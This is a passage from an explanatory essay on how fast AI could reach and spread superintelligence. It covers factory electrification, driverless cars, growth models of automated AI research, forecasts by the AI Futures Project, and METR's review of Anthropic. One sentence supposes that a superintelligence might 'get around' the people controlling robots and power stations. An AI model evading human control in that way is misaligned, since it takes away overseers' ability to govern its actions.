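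By this measure, the first nuclear weapons weren't an improvement. The comparison is rough and somewhat unfair to them, because the figures for chemical explosives leave out the bomb casings and the comparison leaves out the planes needed to deliver the bombs. One aircraft could now destroy a city, and that changed warfare regardless of the price per ton.

Some of the other jumps had much less practical value. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words, and the cable failed within weeks. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, but the shells were small and too inaccurate to hit a target smaller than a city. The *Great Eastern*, about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, never attracted enough passengers and ran at a loss for years.

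Across the whole study, discontinuities were most common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for all the others. The three trends that came closest to measuring overall value had none, though three is a very small sample and such trends are hard to measure. This pattern fits Christiano's view that progress is smoother on whatever people are directly trying to improve.

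A jump in a single feature matters most when that feature limited overall performance, as the weight of explosives limited what bombers could do. An AI that suddenly does far better on one benchmark may therefore be no more useful than its predecessor.

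## Electric motors and driverless cars

Even a clearly useful technology can take decades to change the economy. Many people who doubt a fast takeoff expect the same of AI, because companies, laws and habits change slowly no matter how clever the machines are. The example they cite most often is the electric motor.

### Forty years to electrify the factory

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow joked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The economic historian Paul David responded in 1990 with "The Dynamo and the Computer", a study of how electric power spread. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023) quotes David's observation that electric light was about as old in 1900 as the microprocessor was in 1990. Only 3% of American homes had electric lighting by 1900.

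Factories were also slow to adopt electric motors. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) dates their first use in a factory to about 1883. Motors provided less than 5% of the power for driving American factory machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929.

The benefits arrived even later. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that the output American manufacturers got from a given amount of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

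In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, and all the shafts turned even if only one machine was in use. At first, manufacturers just replaced the engine with a large electric motor. One motor at a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms. Later they gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel was at most about 3% of the cost of making something, so this saved less than 1% of the total cost.

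The large gains came from giving every machine its own motor. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, build lighter single-storey buildings, and repair one section while the rest kept running. In 1901, an engineering professor reported that factories often got 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. Yet some engineers were still defending shared motors in 1926.

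David's main explanation was that old factories still worked, so it didn't pay to tear them down. The new designs also needed architects and engineers who had learned from experience how to adapt them to each industry. David and Wright add that electricity became much cheaper after about 1914, and that the end of mass immigration pushed up wages, which gave employers another reason to reorganise. Electrification was therefore only one cause of the boom, and estimates of its share of productivity growth in the 1920s range from a quarter to a half.

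In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron (2025) studied individual factories in North Carolina, including 714 cotton mills. The share of mills that used electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926, and those that switched became more productive than those that didn't. Mills that had invested in water power switched more slowly than steam-powered ones. Businesses without the financial advantages of a corporation were also slower to switch, as were factories more than 30 kilometres from a hydroelectric plant.

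Part of the forty years went into improving the technology. The motors of 1883 usually had less than one horsepower, and in 1891 steam was still cheaper for large factories. By 1901 engineers knew how to get the main benefit, but industry as a whole took another two decades to get it.

### How long adoption usually takes

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them, on average, 45 years after their invention. Good records of first use are rare, so they inferred adoption dates from how use grew later. In a 2008 draft, they estimated that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, 25 years after the country's first steamboat patent.

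Newer technologies spread faster. In the draft, the lag between invention and adoption was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later than another. The lag can't keep shrinking at that rate indefinitely. ChatGPT came out 140 years after the 1882 start date for electricity, so its lag would have to be 60 years shorter than electricity's, but electricity's whole lag was less than 60 years.

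*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, extends the method to 31 technologies.

| Technology | Invention date used | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 years |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 years |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 years |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
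| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

The trend Fink and colleagues fitted to their data implies a lag of about eight years for a technology invented in 2022. The averages include many poor countries, and the measures differ between technologies. The 4G figure, for example, is based on how many people live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it.

The invention dates matter even more. The 37-year lag for electric cars starts with a General Motors prototype from 1973, and much of that time went into making batteries good enough. Adoption lags therefore include much of the time a technology takes to become worth adopting. A superintelligence would already be extremely capable at the start of its lag, so the lag could be much shorter than these averages.

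AI researchers' estimates of how long AI will take to spread are very unstable. According to Sarma and colleagues, the forecast delay between capability and full automation fell from 104 years in one survey to 69 years in the 2023 survey, conducted a year later.

### Driverless cars

In 1995, a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a drive across the United States, while researchers worked the pedals. DARPA, the US military's research agency, later held three contests for vehicles with nobody inside.

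| Contest | Course | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2004 | 142 miles of desert | nobody finished, and the best vehicle went about 7 miles |
| October 2005 | 132 miles of desert | five finished, led by Stanford University's car |
| November 2007 | 60 miles of streets in a mock town, with traffic | six finished, led by Carnegie Mellon's car |

The field went from total failure to five finishers in 19 months, but a driverless taxi service for the general public came 15 years after that first successful desert race in 2005. Google started its own project in 2009 and hired several of the contestants. Waymo, the company that grew out of the project, opened the service near Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020.

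By November 2026, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week, according to Fortune. Waymo analyzed over 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

#### Rare situations

Most driving is routine, and the 2007 cars could already do a good deal of it. The hard part is handling the enormous number of unusual situations. If a situation comes up once in a million miles on average, there is a 37% chance that a test fleet will drive a million miles without meeting it. A typical American would take about 75 years to drive that far. A driver who meets such a situation has usually never seen it before, but usually copes because people understand a lot about the world besides driving.

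Waymo's cars still get some of these situations wrong. On November 11, 2026, California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars kept running on city streets. Carscoops reported at the end of the month that Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which had no fix yet.

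#### Proof of safety

Deaths on American roads are rare, at roughly 1.1 per 100 million miles driven. A fleet that was only as safe as human drivers would have a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. Two RAND researchers calculated in 2016 that a hundred cars would need more than 12 years to drive that far, even at 25 miles an hour day and night. A company therefore needs a large fleet on the road before it can prove that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

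Injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them accumulates sooner. In 2023, Waymo reported 85% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its first 7 million driverless miles. By then the cars were probably safer than people, at least on the roads where Waymo chose to operate.

#### Regulation

Arizona put very few legal obstacles in Waymo's way, yet its public driverless service in Phoenix didn't start until 2020, so most of the delay until then must have had other causes. California allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco in August 2023, almost three years after the Phoenix launch. Regulation can explain some of that difference, but San Francisco is also a harder place to drive.

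The time spent on safety overlaps with the time spent on regulation, because officials want evidence that only driving can provide. They can also withdraw permission quickly. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. General Motors stopped funding the service a year later.

Most of the delay in driverless cars came before they were good enough to adopt, although they are often cited as a case of slow adoption. Starting from the 2005 race, they took about 18 years to become safer than people by Waymo's measure. This is evidence against the idea that a method's first success always leads quickly to superhuman performance, and it applies most directly to systems that have to learn about the world from driving. Adoption is only now becoming the main constraint, since Americans make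 several hundred million car trips a day and Waymo provides about 70,000.

### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known version of the slow-adoption argument in an April 2025 essay. "AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will transform the economy and society, but over decades. Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the essay's stages of technological change with legal research. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a research tool for lawyers is innovation, and getting law firms to use the tool is diffusion.

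Narayanan and Kapoor think each stage has its own speed limit:

- Inventors have already used most of the text on the internet, so AI increasingly has to learn from experience in the real world.
- Developers of applications have to turn an ability that usually works into a product that people can rely on, which is especially slow where mistakes can kill.
- Organisations have to retrain staff, reorganise work and sometimes wait for new laws. As with factories, much of the benefit comes only after they reorganise.

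If AI has to learn by doing, and people are slow to let it do things, then slow adoption also delays invention. According to *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, a central question is whether developers can build AGI entirely inside a lab.

The evidence so far is mixed. Driverless cars needed millions of miles on real roads. But AI became superhuman at proving theorems by practising on problems a computer can check, and no mathematics department had to adopt it first. Most research and office work falls between these cases.

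In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued again in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, rather than when they develop it, so society has many chances to shape the results. They said this would hold even if AI began to improve itself. The argument is weaker for an AI lab's own research, because a lab can use a new model internally as soon as it works, which makes development and deployment almost the same thing.

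*AI is not normal technology*, a critical response to the essay, accepts that AI will spread slowly in safety-critical fields. Its main objection is that the essay understates how much AI could change human life, which concerns the size of the change more than its speed.

### Waiting for experiments

Some delays have nothing to do with human institutions. If a test takes a year, a cleverer scientist still has to wait a year for the result. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turned this into a simple model in which researchers choose ideas to test:

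chance that a test succeeds = β + (1 − β) × r

Intelligence, β, is the probability that the researcher picks the best idea available. Otherwise, the researcher picks one at random. The share of ideas that would work is r.

Suppose 1% of ideas would work. An ordinary researcher with a β of 0.1 succeeds in 10.9% of tests, and a superintelligence with a β of 0.9 succeeds in 90.1%. If each test takes a year, the ordinary researcher needs about nine years per success and the superintelligence about 13 months, so the superintelligence is roughly eight times as fast. This ratio can never exceed nine, however rare good ideas become, because 0.9 is nine times 0.1.

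In Luuk's simulations, even a researcher who always chose the best idea took about 95 times as long to finish when each test took 100 times as long. Requiring permission for certain steps also shrank the advantage of intelligence, from 8.6 times to 2.8 times in one digital setting.

The ceiling of nine depends entirely on the chosen values of β. If human scientists pick the best idea only 1% of the time, the ceiling rises to 90. The model also assumes that intelligence can't make a test quicker, but a superintelligence could run many experiments at once, find shortcuts, or learn more from each result. It would still have to wait ten years to find out directly whether a drug prevents heart attacks over ten years.

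Luuk accepts that this limit largely doesn't apply to purely digital work. AI research is mostly digital, although large training runs can take months and somebody has to make the chips. Slow experiments are therefore a much better reason to expect delays in medicine or engineering after superintelligence arrives than to expect a long wait for superintelligence itself.

### Why AI could spread faster than motors

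People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but AI can do some of the work of fitting itself into an organisation. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to make nearly all such work unnecessary by learning each job as a person would. AI is also easy to copy. When Waymo's engineers teach the software to handle a new kind of roadworks, they can send the update to every car, whereas each human driver has to learn separately.

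Chatbots have spread far faster than electric motors did. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and four years later more than a billion people were using AI. OpenAI's annualized revenue had reached about $50 billion by the end of November 2026, though Fortune reported that it had hardly changed in two months.

We can't tell much from these numbers about how much of the world's work AI does. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Most of them used it only occasionally, so it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The survey is too old to describe coding agents, which have since improved enormously, but the difference between how many people use AI and how much work it does still matters, because a billion people can try a technology long before their employers reorganise around it.

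Reorganisation has become cheapest in software. Like manufacturers with old factories, programmers often put up with an old program for years because rewriting it would cost too much. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how AI agents, supervised by one engineer, moved a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. The newsletter Engineer's Codex reported that GitHub had rebuilt the software behind its coding agent in three and a half months. The engineer who led the work put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two.

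If AI can make the same difference to accounting systems, company databases and legal paperwork, the forty years that electric motors took to spread will be a poor guide. But AI can't do this yet for a factory floor or a hospital ward. Even in an office, managers still have to decide who is responsible when the AI makes a mistake.

### A century of progress in a decade

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI will probably produce a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten. They begin by comparing human research effort, which grows by less than 5% a year, with the total cognitive work AI can do, which they estimate is growing more than 500 times as fast.

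If human research effort grows by 4% a year and AI research effort grows 500 times as fast, AI effort grows by 2,000%, or 21-fold, every year. At that pace, AI would go from doing 1% as much research as people to doing 100 times as much in about three years. Progress would speed up by less than a hundredfold, since ideas get harder to find and experiments take time, but a tenfold speedup would be enough for the claim to hold.

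MacAskill and Moorhouse think mathematics, computer science and computational biology would speed up most, while drug development and particle physics would still have to wait for experiments. They also expect institutions to fall behind. Their example is an official American meeting about the first Covid vaccine, held almost a month after the trial results, possibly because the rules required 15 days' notice.

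To show what this would be like, they imagine the events of the last century happening ten times as fast. The first atomic bomb would fall on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project began, and the Cuban missile crisis would be over in 31 hours. Slow human institutions would be part of the danger, because governments would have to make decisions about new weapons before understanding them.

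The forecast assumes that AI can replace human researchers and will keep growing after it does. It also assumes that much of technology can advance with little new physical testing. If the most important fields turn out to depend on slow experiments, progress could be very uneven, with superhuman mathematics and software but medicine that improves only a few times as fast as before.

### What slow adoption can refute

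Some versions of the fast-takeoff claim predict that, soon after a new method succeeds, AI will do most of the world's work or economic output will double within a year. The history of factories is strong evidence against these predictions, and so is the small share of driving that Waymo does after more than twenty years of work on driverless cars. Even a superintelligence would need time to build robots and power stations, and to persuade or get around the people who controlled them.

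This argument is much weaker against the claim that a lab could build superintelligence within two years of a method's first impressive results. Slow adoption could still delay the lab, because it can't afford more chips if customers spend too little, and it can't collect data from jobs they won't let AI do. A shortage of money would matter for an approach that needed ever larger data centres, but hardly at all if Byrnes is right that a few chips are enough.

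An AI could count as superintelligent before it could drive a car or run a hospital, as long as it could learn to do either faster than any person. The shortage of data would be a serious obstacle if the AI had to master every job first.

A technology can also have enormous effects before it spreads. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until 1949, and by then the weapons had changed how other governments thought about war.

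## Models of AI research done by AI

An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as the model is ready, without waiting for customers to reorganise around it. If this speeds up the research, the next model arrives sooner and helps more. In Bostrom's terms, the gap could be short even if progress is difficult, because AI would supply most of the effort.

Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", and an intelligence explosion would leave people far behind. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that the argument implicitly has each machine design a better successor.

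An intelligence explosion isn't guaranteed even if each machine builds a better one. If each improvement were half as large as the one before, the total would never exceed twice the first. Progress speeds up only if the AIs doing the research improve faster than the remaining problems get harder, a condition economists had already expressed as an equation.

### The standard model

Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe how research drives economic growth. For AI, it looks like this:

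dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

- A is software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a fixed set of chips can do, and dA/dt is the speed at which it rises.
- L is the amount of research labour.
- δ is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ determines how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way.
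- β determines how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves.

The number of human researchers changes slowly. Once AI does all the research, however, L depends on the software. If C is the compute available for running AI researchers, then L equals C times A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many of them. Substituting C times A for L gives:

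growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas are harder to find. The growth rate therefore rises if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller.

C is fixed here, unlike in Davidson's 2023 model, so any speed-up has to come from software. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) focus on this case in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* because a company can give its AI researchers better software almost immediately, whereas new chips take years of construction and manufacturing. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

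Papers on this subject use the letter r for two quantities. Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. Ord uses it for 1 + λ − β, the power of A in the equation for dA/dt once AI does the research. Both pass 1 when λ equals β, but elsewhere they usually differ. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, for example, the ratio is 1.6 and the power is 1.3. "Returns" below means the ratio.

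### An example with fixed compute

Suppose AI has just taken over all AI research, the company can't get any more chips, software efficiency takes six months to double for the first time, and β is 1. The table shows how many months the software would need to reach various levels.

| Software efficiency | λ = 1.4 | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the starting level | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 times | 10.5 | 12 | 12.9 |
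| 32 times | 18.6 | 30 | 40 |
| 1,024 times | 23.2 | 60 | 121 |

When λ is 1.4, each doubling takes 2^(−0.4), or about 0.76, times as long as the one before. The first takes six months, the second four and a half, and the tenth about two weeks. An infinite number of doublings would take 6 ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 25 months, so the equation gives infinite efficiency at that point, though something would stop the process before then.

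When λ is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before, and a thousandfold improvement takes ten years.

The cases look very similar at first. After two doublings, less than two and a half months separate the fastest from the slowest. That difference would be hard to detect in noisy data, so a company could be a year into the process without knowing which case it was in.

### How large the returns are

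When research effort grows steadily, returns to research are the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research to date doubles. Tadepalli (2026) compares several estimates of these returns in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, including those of Ho and Whitfill, Davidson and Houlden, and Erdil and colleagues.

| Estimate | Kind of software | Returns | Range |
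|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Chan and colleagues rely mainly on Ho and Whitfill, whose central estimates for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Values above 1 favour an explosion, but only the range for language models lies entirely above 1.

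Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Chan and colleagues combine these values with an estimate that better software currently doubles training efficiency every 4.5 months. If AI took over all the research now and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings, which would take around 17 months.

The 17-month figure depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas Jones's original model and Ord assume that crowding keeps λ at 1 or below. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, the returns (λ/β) are still 1.4, but each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, and the tenfold speed-up takes 31 months. Past data can't easily distinguish these cases because, when research effort and efficiency both grow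 at steady rates, those rates determine the ratio of λ to β but not the difference.

Measuring research effort is also hard. Ho and Whitfill count the people who have published papers in a field. This count misses researchers in neighbouring fields whose ideas contributed to progress, and a broader definition would include people who did not contribute.

The enormous growth in compute over the same years probably makes the estimates too high, because some improvements, such as the transformer, yield much more at large scale than at small scale. Researchers with a fixed supply of chips might have achieved less. But most estimates leave out what developers do after the main training run, such as reinforcement learning or giving a model better tools, and this makes the returns look too low.

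The equation itself could also fail at such speeds. Economists have tested it on economies that grow by a few percent a year, and Chan and colleagues accept that it might not hold for a workforce that grows a hundredfold within months or years. The US research workforce took seven decades to grow that much.

### Compute for experiments

The AI workforce could be huge from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens, or word fragments, a day. In one test, AI models used about half a million tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, the chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The estimate also assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models.

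All these AI researchers would have to share the company's chips for experiments. Suppose an experiment is informative only if it uses at least 1% as much compute as the largest training run. The company can then run at most a hundred experiments with the compute for one such run, however many researchers it has. More efficient algorithms don't help, because researchers then have to test ideas for a more powerful model, which requires larger experiments.

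Whitfill and Wu studied this problem in 2025. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to keep growing in proportion to the largest training runs. It is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way. Researchers already use very small models to predict how much a larger one will gain from extra data and compute, and millions of AI researchers might find better ways to do this. But small experiments can also mislead. The transformer had only a modest advantage at small scale, so anyone who judged it by that would have underestimated it.

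It also matters how far thinking can replace experiments. If researchers and compute are needed in fixed proportions, like drivers and lorries, more researchers without more chips add nothing. Extra researchers still help if careful reasoning can show in advance which experiments are worth running. Tadepalli notes that existing estimates cover almost the whole range between these two cases.

This uncertainty is a good reason to doubt that a company could speed up its research tenfold with its existing chips. It matters much less for the method Byrnes expects, because useful experiments on that method would need only a few chips.

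Training data could run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that, after 2028, new internet text won't keep up with even today's pace of progress. AI researchers can get around part of this problem by changing AI software, measuring the results and learning from them.

### Tasks that resist automation

The standard model assumes that AI can do every part of AI research. If people still have to do some of it, they could hold up everything else. Tadepalli derives a limit on how much research a company could do with unlimited AI labour:

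maximum research = H ÷ s^(1/(1−σ))

H is the amount of research the human staff could do alone, and s is the share of tasks that only people can do. The number σ is between 0 and 1, and is higher if extra work on one task can partly make up for less work on another.

If people still have to do a tenth of the tasks and σ is 0, so that every task needs a fixed amount of work, research can be at most ten times as fast as with people alone. With Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the limit is about 370 times. If the human share falls to one hundredth, the limits rise to 100 and about 130,000 times.

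AI therefore doesn't have to automate everything for progress to keep speeding up, as long as the human share shrinks quickly enough. But the limit is very sensitive to σ, and economists have mostly taken their estimates of σ from studies of the wider economy. Nobody has directly measured how much an AI company's research would slow down if, for example, its models could write all the code but people still had to choose every research project.

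#### More researchers and better ones

Tadepalli distinguishes efficiency, which is how much work AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, from capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all. In the standard model, a large enough group of weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

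In Tadepalli's version, an explosion requires fast progress in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, a company gets more and more AI labour for the same tasks, and people become the bottleneck on the others. If only capability improves, the company has to spread a fixed amount of AI labour over more and more tasks.

Tadepalli then estimates efficiency returns and capability returns separately. The efficiency of AI models has been rising about 2.5-fold a year and the research staff of leading labs about 2.4-fold, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold. For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons. If research tasks vary in length much as METR's test tasks do, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work, which gives capability returns of 3.45.

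Both figures are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, 49% of the draws produced an explosion. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because the ranges only reflect what researchers have published so far. The pace of efficiency progress mattered most. None of the draws in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did.

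The capability estimate is probably too optimistic. Models are still weak at tasks that need judgement, and a longer time horizon may not change that. If those tasks make up much of what people still do, the human share will shrink more slowly than Tadepalli assumes.

The distinction also affects whether an explosion would close the gap at all. Ord says the standard model describes an efficiency or labour explosion. It produces more researchers of a given quality, and a hundred million good researchers aren't the same as a superintelligence. Ord still treats the model as something like a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But he doubts that even unlimited compute would make today's methods superhuman at work that nobody can score reliably.

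### Training runs and vertical asymptotes

AI researchers can't benefit from a new model until it has finished training, which can take three months or more for the largest ones. The standard equation treats every improvement as taking effect immediately. In the example with a λ of 1.4, software becomes more than 5,000 times as efficient within two years. If better software reached the AI researchers only once every three months, it would be about 26 times as efficient after two years and would pass 1,000 times at the end of the third.

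Ord calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the generation time. He proves that capability can approach infinity by a fixed date, which would look like a vertical asymptote on a graph, only under two conditions:

- The lengths of all the cycles, however many there are, add up to a finite total.
- The improvements from all the cycles add up to more than any limit.

If the cycles last one year, half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, infinitely many of them fit into two years, so even a fixed improvement in every cycle produces a vertical asymptote. If they last one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit, so there is no asymptote even if each cycle improves the AI by a vastly larger factor than the last. A minimum cycle length, such as a day, also rules out an asymptote.

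It seems almost certain that each round of AI self-improvement will take some minimum time. Some feedback loops are very quick, such as an AI rewriting the program that gives it tools, but Ord expects them to run out of improvements soon if the model itself doesn't change. Others take months, like the main training run, or decades, like inventing a new way to print chips. Companies can shorten the wait by repeatedly improving a model after its main training run, or by finding ways to train it faster. Chan and colleagues don't know how far either approach can go.

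Ord considers a different path plausible, in which progress starts at the pace of human research and speeds up as AI shortens each cycle. When the cycles can't get any shorter, progress settles into a much faster but steady exponential, and it levels off as the easy gains run out. The plateau could be well below the highest intelligence that physics allows if, for example, neural networks turn out to have limits that other kinds of AI don't.

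The theorem is therefore a strong argument against taking the infinities in these models literally, but it does little to rule out a short gap, because reaching superintelligence would take only a finite improvement. If AI already does all the research at the start, a 26-fold increase in software efficiency over two years might be enough.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project has tried to turn this feedback loop into dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI, founded the group, and he wrote *AI 2027* with the forecaster Eli Lifland and others. They track several milestones on the way to superintelligence:

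- An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- A superhuman AI researcher can replace even the best human AI researchers.
- A top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The forecasts combine estimates of how much work lies between milestones and how much AI speeds it up. As a commenter on the blog Interconnects summarises the original argument, people without AI help might need about five years to get from AI that can do all research engineering to AI that can do all AI research. If AI made the work five times as fast on average, they would need one year.

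The date of the automated coder is a separate estimate, and Kokotajlo's rough figures from the summer of 2026 give one. He guessed that AI had doubled the speed of programmers at leading companies, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The extra speed would have to rise from 1 to 19 times the unaided speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and so puts the date in the first half of 2028.

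#### Five forecasts in twenty months

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, placed the whole takeoff, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, in a single year. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo thought at the time that 2027 was the most likely year for the intelligence explosion, but his median was 2028, and his co-authors' medians were later.

| Date of forecast | What the forecasters expected |
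|---|---|
| April 2025 | intelligence explosion in 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| End of 2025 | automated coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or early 2032 (Lifland) |
| February 2026 | takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029, if progress continues at 65% of the scenario's pace |
| April 2026 | automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 |

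The February figure comes from *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which compared the pace of actual events with that of the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff to delay the takeoff somewhat further, before counting any help from AI. By July, new data had raised their estimate of the actual pace from 65% to about 75% of the scenario's.

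*q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains the change in April. METR's time horizons were growing faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland had assumed. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. The lower requirement alone removes more than one and a half doublings, or about six months at the pace he was assuming.

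The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) describes several new ways to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. The largest change followed a November report by METR, which the group took to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given a less than 4% chance of such a speed-up by then.

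| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend AI company staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's model that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

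The authors also gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. Their forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because they rely on overlapping data from a few companies over a short period. Three of them only extend a recent trend. The earliest date comes from a model in which the present situation had been very unlikely. Discarding the runs that don't match reality is sensible if the model is basically right and only its inputs were wrong. If the model is missing something, the remaining runs may match the 1.7-fold speed-up for the wrong reasons. When the AI Futures Project also required the runs to match a smaller, 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later. The group could not settle why its model had been wrong.

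Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. But he would be surprised if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028, unless people slowed AI down. He thinks much of the evidence had been available for months and that many forecasters were correcting an earlier failure to use it.

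The forecasts of when takeoff starts have moved by years in both directions. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites the group's estimate of how long takeoff would last: going from an automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI would take about a year and a half at full speed.

Gan's own model of that period shows how uneven progress could be. Capability rises from 0 at the automated coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. Compute doubles every six months, research speed grows with the square root of compute, and AI at the end of the period makes research ten times as fast as AI at the beginning does. Under these assumptions, capability takes about 15 months to reach 0.5 and three more to reach 1.

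## Measured speed-ups at Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, outsiders had to estimate how much AI was speeding up AI research from small experiments and whatever the companies chose to publish. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic gave METR much fuller access to its internal data. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

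### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the work. From August 12 to October 29, a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

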